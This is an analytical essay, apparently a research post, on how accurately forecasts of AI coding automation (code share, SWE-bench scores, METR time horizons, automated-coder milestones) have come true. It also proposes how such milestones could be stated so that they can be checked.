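The press soon reported the forecast in different ways. TechSpot wrote that AI *will* generate 95 percent of code by 2030, and R&D World wrote that it *could*. PC Gamer applied the forecast to Microsoft's own code instead of code in general. These differences affect how the forecast would be graded, because Microsoft could reach 95 percent years before the world's banks and hospitals do, and "could" is as hard to prove wrong as Amodei's "may".

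Scott was fairly explicit, and clearer than Amodei, that his 95 percent forecast was about the share of code AI would write, not the share of engineers' tasks it would complete. "It doesn't mean that the AI is doing the software engineering job," he said. He expected "authorship" to remain human, with engineers describing what they wanted instead of typing it in a programming language.

At about the same time, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, estimated that AI would handle 20 to 30 percent of coding tasks. The two men may not disagree, although articles presented their predictions as opposed. If Krishna meant lines of code, his estimate was already nearly out of date, because Google had reported 25 percent five months earlier. If he meant whole tasks, both predictions could be right, because AI could write 95 percent of the code and still complete only 30 percent of the tasks.

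Scott's forecast now looks cautious, at least for large technology companies. On the log-odds scale, Google's rise from 25 to 50 percent was as large as its rise from 50 to 75, but the first took about a year and the second about six months. Google would reach 95 percent around December 2027 at the slower rate, or around February 2027 at the faster one. Either date would be more than two years earlier than Scott forecast. The last few percent might take longer, for instance if some of Google's code is too sensitive for AI to edit. The rest of the world's programmers could also be well behind Google.

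### Nearly all the code, but much less of the work

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. By then AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code. But a person still had to steer the AI or contribute on about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

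These findings are easy to reconcile. Suppose a team makes 100 changes of 100 lines each. AI handles 12 of them alone and writes 80 lines of each of the other 88, so it writes 82 percent of the code. If it improves and writes 99 lines of each of those 88, its share of the code rises to 99 percent, but it still handles only 12 changes alone.

The one line the engineer writes may also be the hardest part. An engineer might spend a day finding out why a payment occasionally goes through twice, then tell an agent which condition to add. The agent writes all the code for that task, although the engineer did nearly all the work. Even Willison's 95 percent includes code he more or less dictated, by telling a model to rename a variable or add a particular line.

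Some tasks, such as deciding what to build, take up engineers' time but produce no code, so a count of lines leaves them out. Anthropic says that a new engineer there might have to fix a broken export button, a more experienced one to find out why a network slows down under heavy load, and a senior one to decide what the team should build next quarter. Claude can do a lot of the first two kinds of work, but Anthropic finds that it still lags well behind people at choosing goals.

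The share of code written by AI also rises when agents write small tools that nobody would otherwise have built. Anthropic acknowledges that its eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

The 88 percent figure, however, counts a person who gives the AI one sentence of guidance the same as one who rewrites half of the change. Developers may also step in out of habit, or because their company requires it, when the AI could have managed by itself. So AI could probably have handled more than the 12 percent it did alone.

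Greenblatt also doubts that code share is a good measure of automation, because nobody knows how to convert it into a speed-up for engineers. But Greenblatt thinks some versions, especially AI's share of merged lines, are worth tracking because they are easier to measure than the speed-up and have some value for predicting it. Anthropic's record partly supports this. Claude's share of merged code there rose from a few percent to about half and then to more than 80 percent over the same 15 months in which Claude went from suggesting snippets to working on its own for hours.

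The share of code written by AI becomes a less useful measure as it approaches 100 percent, as a benchmark does when it saturates. If one company reports 97 percent and another 99, the difference may come entirely from how they count autocomplete or automatically generated files.

Greenblatt had asked Anthropic to publish its figure somewhere more official than an interview and explain what it counted. The company's 2026 figure, with its footnote, meets much of that request. The figure is also lower than those the company's leaders had been giving, which makes it more believable.

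### The Davos forecast

By the time Anthropic published that figure, Amodei had made a much stronger prediction. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said AI might be doing most or all of what software engineers do, from start to finish, within six to twelve months. This forecast is about tasks, not lines of code. The six months ended in July 2026, and the twelve end in January 2027.

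The Davos prediction went far beyond what Greenblatt had expected three months earlier. Greenblatt's median date for fully automating research engineering at the leading AI company was around the start of 2032, though Greenblatt thought it could plausibly happen before 2029.

With a few weeks left, the prediction that AI would write "all" code looks wrong. In October, OpenAI's agents working alone failed at more than half of the two-to-eight-hour tasks that researchers gave them. In August, Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development. People were still involved in most of Google DeepMind's code changes.

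"Most" is harder to rule out. Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude succeeded in 76 percent of Claude Code sessions on the most open-ended problems, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counted as a success if Claude clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. But another copy of Claude judged the sessions, and the figure again leaves out work that engineers didn't delegate. Someone could probably defend "most" in January by counting only delegated tasks, each equally, but it would be very hard to defend by counting all the hours that engineers work. Amodei didn't specify which he meant.

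## How accurate have dated forecasts of coding scores and time horizons been?

Amodei's forecasts were hard to grade because he didn't specify how to count code. Other forecasters have avoided that problem by naming a benchmark and predicting the best score on it by a certain date. Only a few of these forecasts have come due, and most of those were about 2025.

### The AI 2025 survey

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to predict how far AI would get by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that 421 people took part, most of whom had heard about the survey on X or in AI Digest's newsletter. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. A few had strong forecasting records, and Cotra came third.

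The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that the group's forecast on each question is the median of the participants' median forecasts. A leaderboard also ranked individuals, with separate rankings for people who answered before and after OpenAI announced its o3 model. Later entrants had an advantage because o3 raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified from 55 to 71.7 percent.

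| Benchmark | Best score after o3 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing issues in Python projects) | 71.7 percent | 88 percent | 80.9 percent |
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35 percent | 62 percent | 82 percent |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5 percent | 60 percent | 72.6 percent |
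| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24 percent | 40 percent | 40.7 percent |

The group's forecasts were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high only on SWE-bench Verified, where they missed by seven points. That forecast implied that the best model would fail 60 of the 500 problems, but it failed about 95. The group expected a gain of 16 points over o3's score, and the actual gain was 9.

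Some participants seem to have started from the older score of 55 percent, because AI Digest didn't update the reference scores until several weeks after the survey opened. That should have lowered their forecasts, so it can't explain why the group overshot.

Forecasters who explained their high predictions gave sensible reasons. Coding problems seemed well suited to the new reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI companies were training hard for this benchmark, and scores often climb quickly once they start rising. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and finds it slightly puzzling that scores didn't end up closer to 90 percent.

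Epoch AI doubts that faulty problems were to blame, since it estimates that 5 to 10 percent of the problems are faulty. The roughly 82 faulty problems in OpenAI's audit suggest a larger share, and a model that failed all of them could score at most 84 percent. Models sometimes pass faulty problems, but Epoch AI also reports that all the models it had run on the benchmark had together solved 87 percent of it. For the median forecast to be correct, one model would have had to solve more problems than all of those models combined.

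### AI 2027's forecast of 85 percent

The AI Futures Project's forecast for the same benchmark was too high. *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario of how AI might develop through 2027, forecast that agents would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the best actual score as 74.5 percent, by Claude Opus 4.1. The forecast started from 72 percent, so the actual gain was 2.5 points rather than the predicted 13.

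The group also calculated a "pace of progress" for each of its numerical predictions. A pace of 1 means progress kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means it went half as fast. Overall, it estimated a pace of about 0.65.

This estimate depends on the weighting, as coverage does. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the group first combined the predictions within each category to keep those seven from dominating the result. Counting all 15 separately gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The group's choice seems reasonable, and it gave a less flattering result.

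The grade for time horizons depends on which version of the forecast is used. METR's 80 percent horizon had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the group's April 2025 model at the scenario's speed, so by that measure the forecast was almost exactly right. But the group had also published a graph with a faster curve, which contained an error. Progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that curve, which would make the forecast look much too aggressive.

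### How many attempts count?

People had been arguing about the 85 percent forecast since the summer of 2025. In July, *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) put the best score at 75 percent, ten points short. A commenter replied that the best score was 73, 75 or 80.2 percent, depending on the rule. The 73 percent was for a single attempt at each problem, and the 75 percent came from the benchmark's public leaderboard. The 80.2 percent was Anthropic's figure for Claude Sonnet 4 when it made several attempts in parallel and a scoring model picked one to submit. (This is stricter than pass@5, because only the submitted attempt counts.)

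In October, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) used the most generous rule, counting the 82 percent that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached with parallel attempts on 29 September. The post called this "remarkably close" because it was three points short and one month late. A commenter objected that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many attempts Claude had made, and that the model that scored the attempts might not work on projects outside the benchmark. The post's author replied that benchmarks measure capability, not cost, and that no amount of spending would have produced such a score a year earlier.

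Either rule is defensible, but the starting and final scores have to follow the same one. The last column of this table is the actual gain divided by the gain needed to reach 85 percent.

| Rule | Best score when *AI 2027* came out | Best score by end of August 2025 | Share of the forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's own figures | 72 percent | 74.5 percent | 19 percent |
| Public leaderboard | 65.4 percent | 75.2 percent | 50 percent |
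| Parallel attempts | 70.3 percent | 80.2 percent | 67 percent |

The forecast was too high under every rule, by 5 to 10 points, and the actual gain was between a fifth and two thirds of what the scenario predicted.

The date was unclear too. One of the scenario's co-authors said in July that "mid-2025" was supposed to mean the end of August, but admitted never having made that clear. This made little difference, because the top score on the leaderboard didn't change between June and October.

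A commenter who tracks 53 of the scenario's claims wrote in 2026 that companies' best reported scores had plausibly passed 85 percent, about 10 to 12 months after the mid-2025 target. That is a long delay for a forecast made less than five months before its target date.

### Cotra's two forecasts

In January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50 percent time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and continuing at that rate would give somewhat less than 20 hours. Growth seemed to have sped up recently, so Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40.

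Seven weeks later, Cotra called this forecast "much too conservative". Claude Opus 4.6 had come out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, but the model at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that would take people more than eight hours. Cotra thought agents were unlikely to still fail at half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress, and now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours at the end of the year.

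Greenblatt had a similar experience, Redwood Research reports. Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were both well above Greenblatt's expectations. Greenblatt raised them in response, and Opus 4.6 still exceeded them.

But the longest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November was 27 hours, much closer to Cotra's January forecast than to the March one. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the figure will be about 35 hours at the end of December, within Cotra's original range of 15 to 40 hours. At that rate, it will reach 100 hours in about June 2027.

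The comparison isn't entirely fair, because METR's old suite couldn't measure such long horizons reliably and the 27-hour figure comes from new tasks. Cotra made the March guess about the sort of tasks in the old suite, and also predicted that METR would struggle to create enough new tasks of that sort.

There is some evidence that the new tasks give lower horizons. At the current pace, Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon would have grown to about 50 hours by November, but the measured figure is around half of that. The five-hour estimate may also have been too high, or growth may have been slower in some months. Running a few older models on the new tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

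If the human times for the new tasks have a systematic error as large as the one ErnestScribbler tested, the true figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours, still well below 100. Cotra had good reasons for abandoning the January forecast, but so far it looks more accurate than the later one.

### Forecasts for the end of 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project closed their second survey on 25 January 2026. Its questions run until 31 December, so nobody can give the forecasts final grades yet. One question is about the doubling time of METR's time horizons, and people also bet on it in Manifold's prediction market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* In about March, traders there gave a 17 percent chance to a doubling time between 3.5 and 4 months, a range that includes METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months. They gave 36 percent to a shorter doubling time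 and 46 percent to a longer one.

If METR releases a clear successor to its suite, with tasks of comparable difficulty at each length, this question is resolved using the new data. Applying that rule may still require judgment. It clearly applies if the new tasks are harder only because they are longer, but if a new ten-hour task is harder than an old one, it's less obvious that the suite counts as a successor.

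A separate survey shows how much the measurement method can matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events) and members of the public. In April and May, they forecast the longest 80 percent time horizon by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

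These forecasts could be about right or far too low. A 50 percent horizon of 27 hours is consistent with an 80 percent horizon of about 2 to 9 hours. Naam's September estimate for the 80 percent horizon is nearly eight times the experts' forecast, but it looks too high because it is about as long as the 50 percent horizon METR measured two months later. METR's figure for the 80 percent horizon will also depend on the choice of curve. In a March note, METR reported that for recent models, other reasonable curves could double the 80 percent horizon and cut the 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent.

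The experts' short-term and long-term forecasts also imply different rates of progress. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December implies a doubling time of about seven months, and at that rate the horizon would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027. But the experts' median forecast for when AI would succeed at 80 percent of eight-hour tasks was 2030. Superforecasters said 2028, which is closer to their short-term forecast, and the public said 2037. The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, or they may have extrapolated a trend for the near date and relied on a general feeling about AI for the distant one.

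### Ceilings

A commenter on the July 2025 post tried to predict SWE-bench Verified scores by extrapolating from those of Anthropic's Sonnet models. These had risen from 33.4 percent in June 2024 to 72.7 percent in May 2025, or about 3.5 points a month. At that rate, they would reach 83 percent at the end of August.

A straight-line extrapolation would pass 100 percent in early 2026, so it has to fail eventually. Extrapolating on the log-odds scale keeps the forecast below 100 percent. The table compares both methods with a third, which also assumes that no model can score above 87 percent, the share of problems that at least one model had solved, according to Epoch AI.

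| Method | End of August 2025 | End of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 83 percent | 98 percent |
| Steady rise in log-odds | 81 percent | 89 percent |
| Steady rise in log-odds, with a ceiling of 87 percent | 78 percent | 83 percent |
| Actual best score, single attempts | 75 percent | 81 percent |

The second method gives almost the same answer for December as the survey's participants did. The participants probably allowed for the usual slowdown near 100 percent but not for a ceiling below it. However, it's easy to pick a good ceiling in hindsight, and even the third method's answer is a little too high. Progress on these tasks may simply have been slower for a few months.

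A few participants forecast an average RE-Bench score above about 1.82, the highest possible given the best achievable result on each of its seven tasks.

Cybench and OSWorld started at 35 and 24.5 percent, which left much more room to rise, and the group's forecasts for both were too low. Forecasters therefore don't always overestimate scores, but the risk that they will seems greatest when scores are already high. That is a problem for forecasts of 95 or 99 percent on a fixed test, because a few faulty problems could make 99 percent unreachable while hardly affecting a forecast of 60 percent.

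Time horizons don't have this problem, but errors in the growth rate compound. Over one year, a doubling time of 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by ten, and one of seven months multiplies it by 3.3. This makes misses look large. Cotra's two forecasts differ by a factor of about four, but that is only around seven months of progress at the current pace. *AI 2027* missed by about ten percentage points, which looks much smaller but took more than seven months to make up.

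### Many forecasters, few results

The AI 2025 survey had 421 participants but only one outcome per question. *AI 2027* missed on the same benchmark in the same year, so its error adds little independent evidence. If the benchmark's faulty problems held scores down, they contributed to both errors.

The survey's other results don't show a clear bias either. The median forecast was too low on four of the five benchmarks, twice by less than one part in 30. If each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least four of the five would miss in the same direction 37.5 percent of the time. It's also too early to judge from these results whether people with short timelines forecast better. Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as everyone else.

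Single forecasts are even harder to judge. Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours left a 40 percent chance that the outcome would fall outside it, so a miss would not have been surprising. Testing whether a forecaster's stated uncertainty is about right would take dozens of such ranges, on questions that don't all depend on the same trend.

Even many forecasts wouldn't help much if the measurements aren't comparable. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones but became an audit of the public data, covering 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions up to 12 August 2026. Only seven of the systems had both a public estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon, too few to forecast one from the other.

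Benchmarks also change. The October 2025 post had to grade *AI 2027*'s forecast for OSWorld on a corrected version of the benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 28 percent on the original and 36 percent on the new version, while OpenAI's Operator fell from 38 to 31 percent, so no single adjustment could convert old scores into new ones.

Costa found a similar problem when comparing seven models that METR had measured on both its original suite and the one it introduced in January 2026. For each doubling of the horizon on the old suite, the horizon on the new one rose by about 1.2 doublings. A forecast of 16-fold growth on the old suite would therefore correspond to 28-fold growth on the new one. With only seven models, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.02 to 1.39 doublings, so the effect might be tiny. METR's estimate of the long-run doubling time stayed at seven months after the change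 of suite, but METR hadn't run the oldest models on the new tasks and reused their old results.

The data also come from few sources, with 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record coming from METR's time-horizon programme. Those 52 results share tasks, graders and statistical choices, so an error in any of these could affect all of them. The record covers only a selection of systems, and METR's share might be lower in a broader one. Costa doesn't blame METR for this concentration, and notes that the audit was possible only because METR documents its limitations so openly. Costa still thinks dated forecasts are worth making, as long as forecasters name the benchmark version, the agent's tools and budget, and the method for connecting old results to new ones.

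The AI Futures Project's latest revision relied heavily on one source. Early in 2026, the group judged that AI was speeding up AI research less than its scenario had predicted. By November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put that speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. The biggest reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic, which estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, so the five-month lead could be much smaller or larger.

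## How can a coding milestone be stated so that it can be checked?

People keep using percentages for coding milestones because percentages are easy to understand. Someone who has never heard of a time horizon knows roughly what "95 percent" means, and can tell that 60 percent this year is better than 40 percent last year. Even a biased measure can track change if the bias stays about the same.

Percentages work best when everyone agrees on the list of tasks and nobody adds to it. Suppose a bank has to move 4,000 programs from an old version of Java to a new one. A program counts as done when it runs on the new version and passes the tests it passed before. If agents have moved 95 percent of the programs, the bank can list the remaining 200 by name, which nobody can do for the last 5 percent of "all coding". Those 200 programs may take as long as the first 3,800 did, but the team can examine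 them to find out. A fixed backlog of bug reports works in much the same way.

Some AI forecasters also state their milestone as a percentage. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a median date of late 2032 for automating more than 99 percent of AI research and development. The target is 99 percent rather than 100 because AI never does all of the work in this model. Once AI does more than half, each further improvement automates a constant fraction of what remains. The AI Futures Project uses a curve for coding that levels off at 105 percent by default, so its model can reach 100 percent on a definite date. The METR note calls the 105 "somewhat arbitrary", but any forecast of "100 percent" needs some assumption of this kind.

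### Percentages as triggers

An organization can also use a round figure to decide when to act. A company might decide to double its security staff once agents complete half of its research tickets without help. Whether the true share that day is 47 or 53 percent hardly matters, provided the company has fixed how it measures the share and acting a little early costs little. The threshold should also be well below the level that worries the company.

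High thresholds make worse triggers than thresholds near 50 percent. On the log-odds scale, the step from 98 to 99 percent is about three times as long as the step from 47 to 53 percent, so an error of one point near the top could delay the response by more than an error of six points in the middle.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that companies could use in their safety frameworks and governments could use in reporting rules. It recommends reading the metrics together. For instance, greater use of AI in high-stakes decisions is more concerning if defects in AI-generated work are also rising.

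A trigger that restricts one model can shift computing power to others. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the next week, in the training work OpenAI analyzed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but increased use for other models offset about 85 percent of that drop. A threshold meant to slow research therefore needs a rule for how the freed computing power can be used.

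### Superhuman coders and automated coders

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a milestone for the *AI 2027* scenario without using a percentage of tasks. A company has a "superhuman coder" when 5 percent of its computing power can run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, and each agent does the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition doesn't cover choosing which experiments to run. At a company with 100 research engineers, it would require 3,000 agents, which together would do as much coding as 90,000 copies of the best engineer.

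The company could check this by timing a sample of tasks, though outsiders would need its cooperation. The main weakness is that the milestone is so demanding that AI could be doing nearly all of the coding before reaching it. Lifland estimated that once AI could do the company's own projects at human speed and cost, reaching the required speed and cost would take about seven more months of progress at the 2024 pace, with an 80 percent range of 1 to 48 months.

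In December 2025 the AI Futures Project switched to a weaker milestone, the "automated coder", which is an AI that a company would keep even if it had to give up all its human software engineers to do so. *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains in a footnote that such an AI, if it existed today, would be as productive alone as human coders without any AI. It doesn't have to beat people at every task, because it can make up for weak areas by being faster at other tasks. This definition avoids the weighting problem because each task counts by how much it affects the whole project.

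The test is hypothetical, however, so it can't settle a disagreement between two forecasters about whether AI has reached the milestone. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that no company will ever face this choice, and that either option would probably ruin a company whose competitors kept both. One of the blog's authors accepted the criticism and asked for a better idea, since the alternatives the group had considered all seemed worse.

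A trial could make the definition less hypothetical. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing teams of people, teams of AIs and mixed teams on the same tasks. If the AI teams did as well as the human teams on a broad sample of a company's projects, the company would be close to having an automated coder. Such trials are expensive, and the results depend on the tasks chosen and the participants' skill.

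The forecast dates have moved a lot. This table gives the median dates of two of the group's members.

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Not given | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
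| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

A superhuman AI researcher can do all AI research and development, including choosing the experiments. In the group's model, it arrives after the automated coder, so the November forecast implies that the automated coder will also probably arrive by the end of 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

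The group says it moved its dates later during 2025 more because it improved its model than because of new evidence about AI. The forecasts are also hard to prove wrong. In August, Lifland's 80 percent range for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Lifland and colleagues also say their dates apply only if development goes as fast as technically feasible, so nobody can grade the forecasts in the ordinary way if governments slow AI down.

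### What does "virtually all" mean?

Some definitions use words instead of a percentage. The AI Futures Project uses "AGI" for an AI at least as good as top human experts at "virtually all" cognitive tasks. One reader called this useless without a definition of "virtually", and compared it to predicting when spaceships will go "almost" as fast as light, since 99 percent of that speed is much harder to reach than 98 percent.

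The METR note's model measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. With a middling value for how hard automation is, effective compute has to grow about 17-fold to raise the automated share from 50 to 73 percent. The note's starting growth rates imply a 13-fold increase each year. If that continued, going from 98 to 99 percent would take about nine months, and going from 98 to 99.9 percent would take more than three years. Two people who agree completely about AI progress could therefore give dates three years apart for "virtually all tasks" if one means 98 percent and the other means 99.9 percent.

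The definition of the automated coder compares total output, so the objection doesn't apply to it in the same way. If a definition relies on "virtually all", the forecaster could list the exceptions. "Everything except approving payments and hiring staff", for example, is easier to check than "virtually all" or 99 percent.

### Forecasting one task at a time

Another option is to forecast a few specific tasks instead of the whole domain. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) does this for three tasks from its author's own work. The author spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each one, then forecast when it would succeed on the first try.

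| Task | Result in early 2026 | Chance by end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | Worked, but gave wrong predictions and lacked features | 10 percent | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from survey data | Too many small errors to be worth fixing | 5 percent | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article onto two websites | Copied the main text to one site but made up the footnotes | 10 percent | Mid-2028 |

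Success means the author would use the result. The AI works alone on the first and third tasks, but gets two rounds of comments on the article, as a human writer would. In the test, about forty comments weren't enough, and the author preferred to start from scratch.

These forecasts are easy to check, because the author can give the same three tasks to the best agent on 31 December. They also come with probabilities, so a failure counts only slightly in the author's favor. If the three outcomes are independent, the forecasts imply a 77 percent chance that AI will fail at all three tasks in 2026.

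However, the judge is the person whose job is at stake, and knows that an AI did the work. Three tasks are also a very small sample of a job. The author expects to move on to other work once AI can do these tasks. The author also warns that forecasts like "this job is just doing Y" tend to be too aggressive, because people often don't notice the next bottleneck until they reach it. For example, if AI wrote better podcast questions than Epoch AI's staff, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording.

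Even a specific forecast can be hard to grade. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions its author made in January, including one that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI proved dozens of obscure theorems, the author decided that this prediction had clearly failed, but then found the case more ambiguous than expected.

### Interventions, speed-ups and spending

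A company that already uses agents could track the number of interventions per completed task and set a target, such as fewer than one intervention per ten tasks. The agents' logs contain most of the data. But the figure also falls if people give agents easier work or stop supervising them. Companies could guard against this by also tracking another metric that Chan and colleagues propose, the share of AI-generated work later found to have defects, broken down by how closely people supervised it.

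Measuring how much faster AI makes a team comes closer to what most people want to know. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate the speed-up minus one, which is zero when AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI made software engineers at the leading companies twice as fast in August 2026, that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. On these estimates, the speed-up minus one rises from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

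The weak point is the starting figure. The next table changes only that.

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Basis | 20-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | Lower figure from METR's second trial, which METR considers too low | Spring 2030 |
| 2 times | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 times | Survey of Anthropic's staff in April | September 2027 |

The growth rate is uncertain too. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest that the speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months. But according to a footnote from the AI Futures Project, the first figure is a median from some of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the second is a geometric mean. Some of the increase could come from comparing different averages of different people. The resolution criteria for a forecast of "a 20-fold speed-up by 2028" would have to include a trial, and by then it may be very hard to find a team willing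 to work without AI.

Spending is much easier to measure. In the blog's comments, someone replied to the reader who criticized the automated coder milestone by suggesting that the milestone be the point when a company's spending on AI reaches a certain fraction of its payroll. Chan and colleagues propose a similar metric, the share of research spending that goes to computing power. Accountants could check either one, and a company that spends as much on AI as on engineers presumably finds both worth the money.

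By one version of this measure, OpenAI may already have passed a milestone. In mid-August its median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, which is more than $150,000 over 250 working days. Epoch AI gives the median pay of an American software engineer as $133,000. OpenAI's researchers probably earn far more than that, and the company doesn't pay its own list prices. People there were still setting the priorities and correcting the agents. The ratio of AI spending to pay would also fall if AI got cheaper, even if the work stayed the same.

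### OpenAI grades its research intern

OpenAI has set one of the few company goals in this area with a clear deadline. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, set deadlines of September 2026 for an AI research assistant at the level of an intern and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher (Jungco, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks" under a person's direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

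Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and published the grade. It also stresses that the definition covers only well-defined tasks that take days, not months, with a person directing the work.

OpenAI had set part of its September definition by March, when *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported that the intern would handle tasks that take a person a few days. But the article described the intern as "autonomous", whereas the September definition requires only work under human direction. Neither version includes a success rate, so "can carry out" might mean nine times out of ten or once in a while.

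Under a stricter definition, OpenAI would probably have missed the deadline. The company's November update gave October success rates for agents working alone, and those rates fall as tasks get longer. Extending that decline to three-day tasks gives a success rate of about 17 percent, well below 50 percent. If the definition allowed human direction and didn't specify a success rate, OpenAI could easily have met the goal. Outsiders can't tell which standard the company had in mind in 2025.

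The result may still be accurate even though OpenAI graded itself, and not all of the company's incentives favor looking impressive. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. A company that wanted only to look impressive would have little reason to make those calls.

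OpenAI also published its methods, arguing that the public needs to know how AI is speeding up research inside the companies to have a real say in how the technology develops. It also hopes that other companies will disclose similar data and that the field will agree on shared standards of measurement. It wants the law to require companies to report their progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The published methods have already helped critics such as Jungco, who used them to warn readers against mistaking agents' running time for research output.

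Outsiders can also write the criteria, ideally before the deadline. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* does this for Anthropic's loosely worded prediction. It lists abilities that the predicted AI should have, such as automating most white-collar work that people can do remotely, and proposes to call the prediction clearly false if AI obviously has none of them by the start of July 2027.

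Independent measurement is harder to arrange, because the data belong to the company. METR, an outside grader, estimated that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted parts of the estimate. OpenAI still has time to let someone else define and measure success for its March 2028 goal.

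### Rewriting the 99 percent forecast

The forecast "AI will do 99 percent of coding tasks by the end of 2027" could become this question:

> Can the best AI system on public sale on 31 December 2027 complete, without help, at least 99 percent of the engineering work in a random sample of tickets from ten named organizations?

The answer would depend on rules like these, which someone would have to publish early in 2027:

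1. The question names all ten organizations. Three could be scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, whose maintainers have already reviewed patches for METR. The other seven should include companies outside the software industry, such as a bank, a hospital group and a car maker.
2. Each organization supplies every ticket it closed between July and September 2027, whether a person or an agent did the work. Older fixes are more likely to be in the AI's training data.
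3. Two engineers estimate how many hours each ticket would take a skilled person without AI. The grader then draws 50 tickets from each organization, with a 40-hour ticket 40 times as likely to come up as a one-hour ticket. Drawing them this way weights the result by hours, so the grader can simply count passes.
4. The AI gets the ticket, along with the code, documents and messages as they were when work on it began. It has one attempt, with no interventions and no access to later versions of the code.
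5. The AI can't cost more than an engineer would, at $100 for each estimated hour. Lifland and Jurkovic use a similar condition in their forecasts, requiring AI to be at least as fast and cheap as a person.
6. Three maintainers who didn't work on the ticket review the AI's change and the change that the organization really merged, without knowing which is which. A change fails only if two of them identify the same specific fault, such as a missed requirement or a bug that the grader can reproduce.
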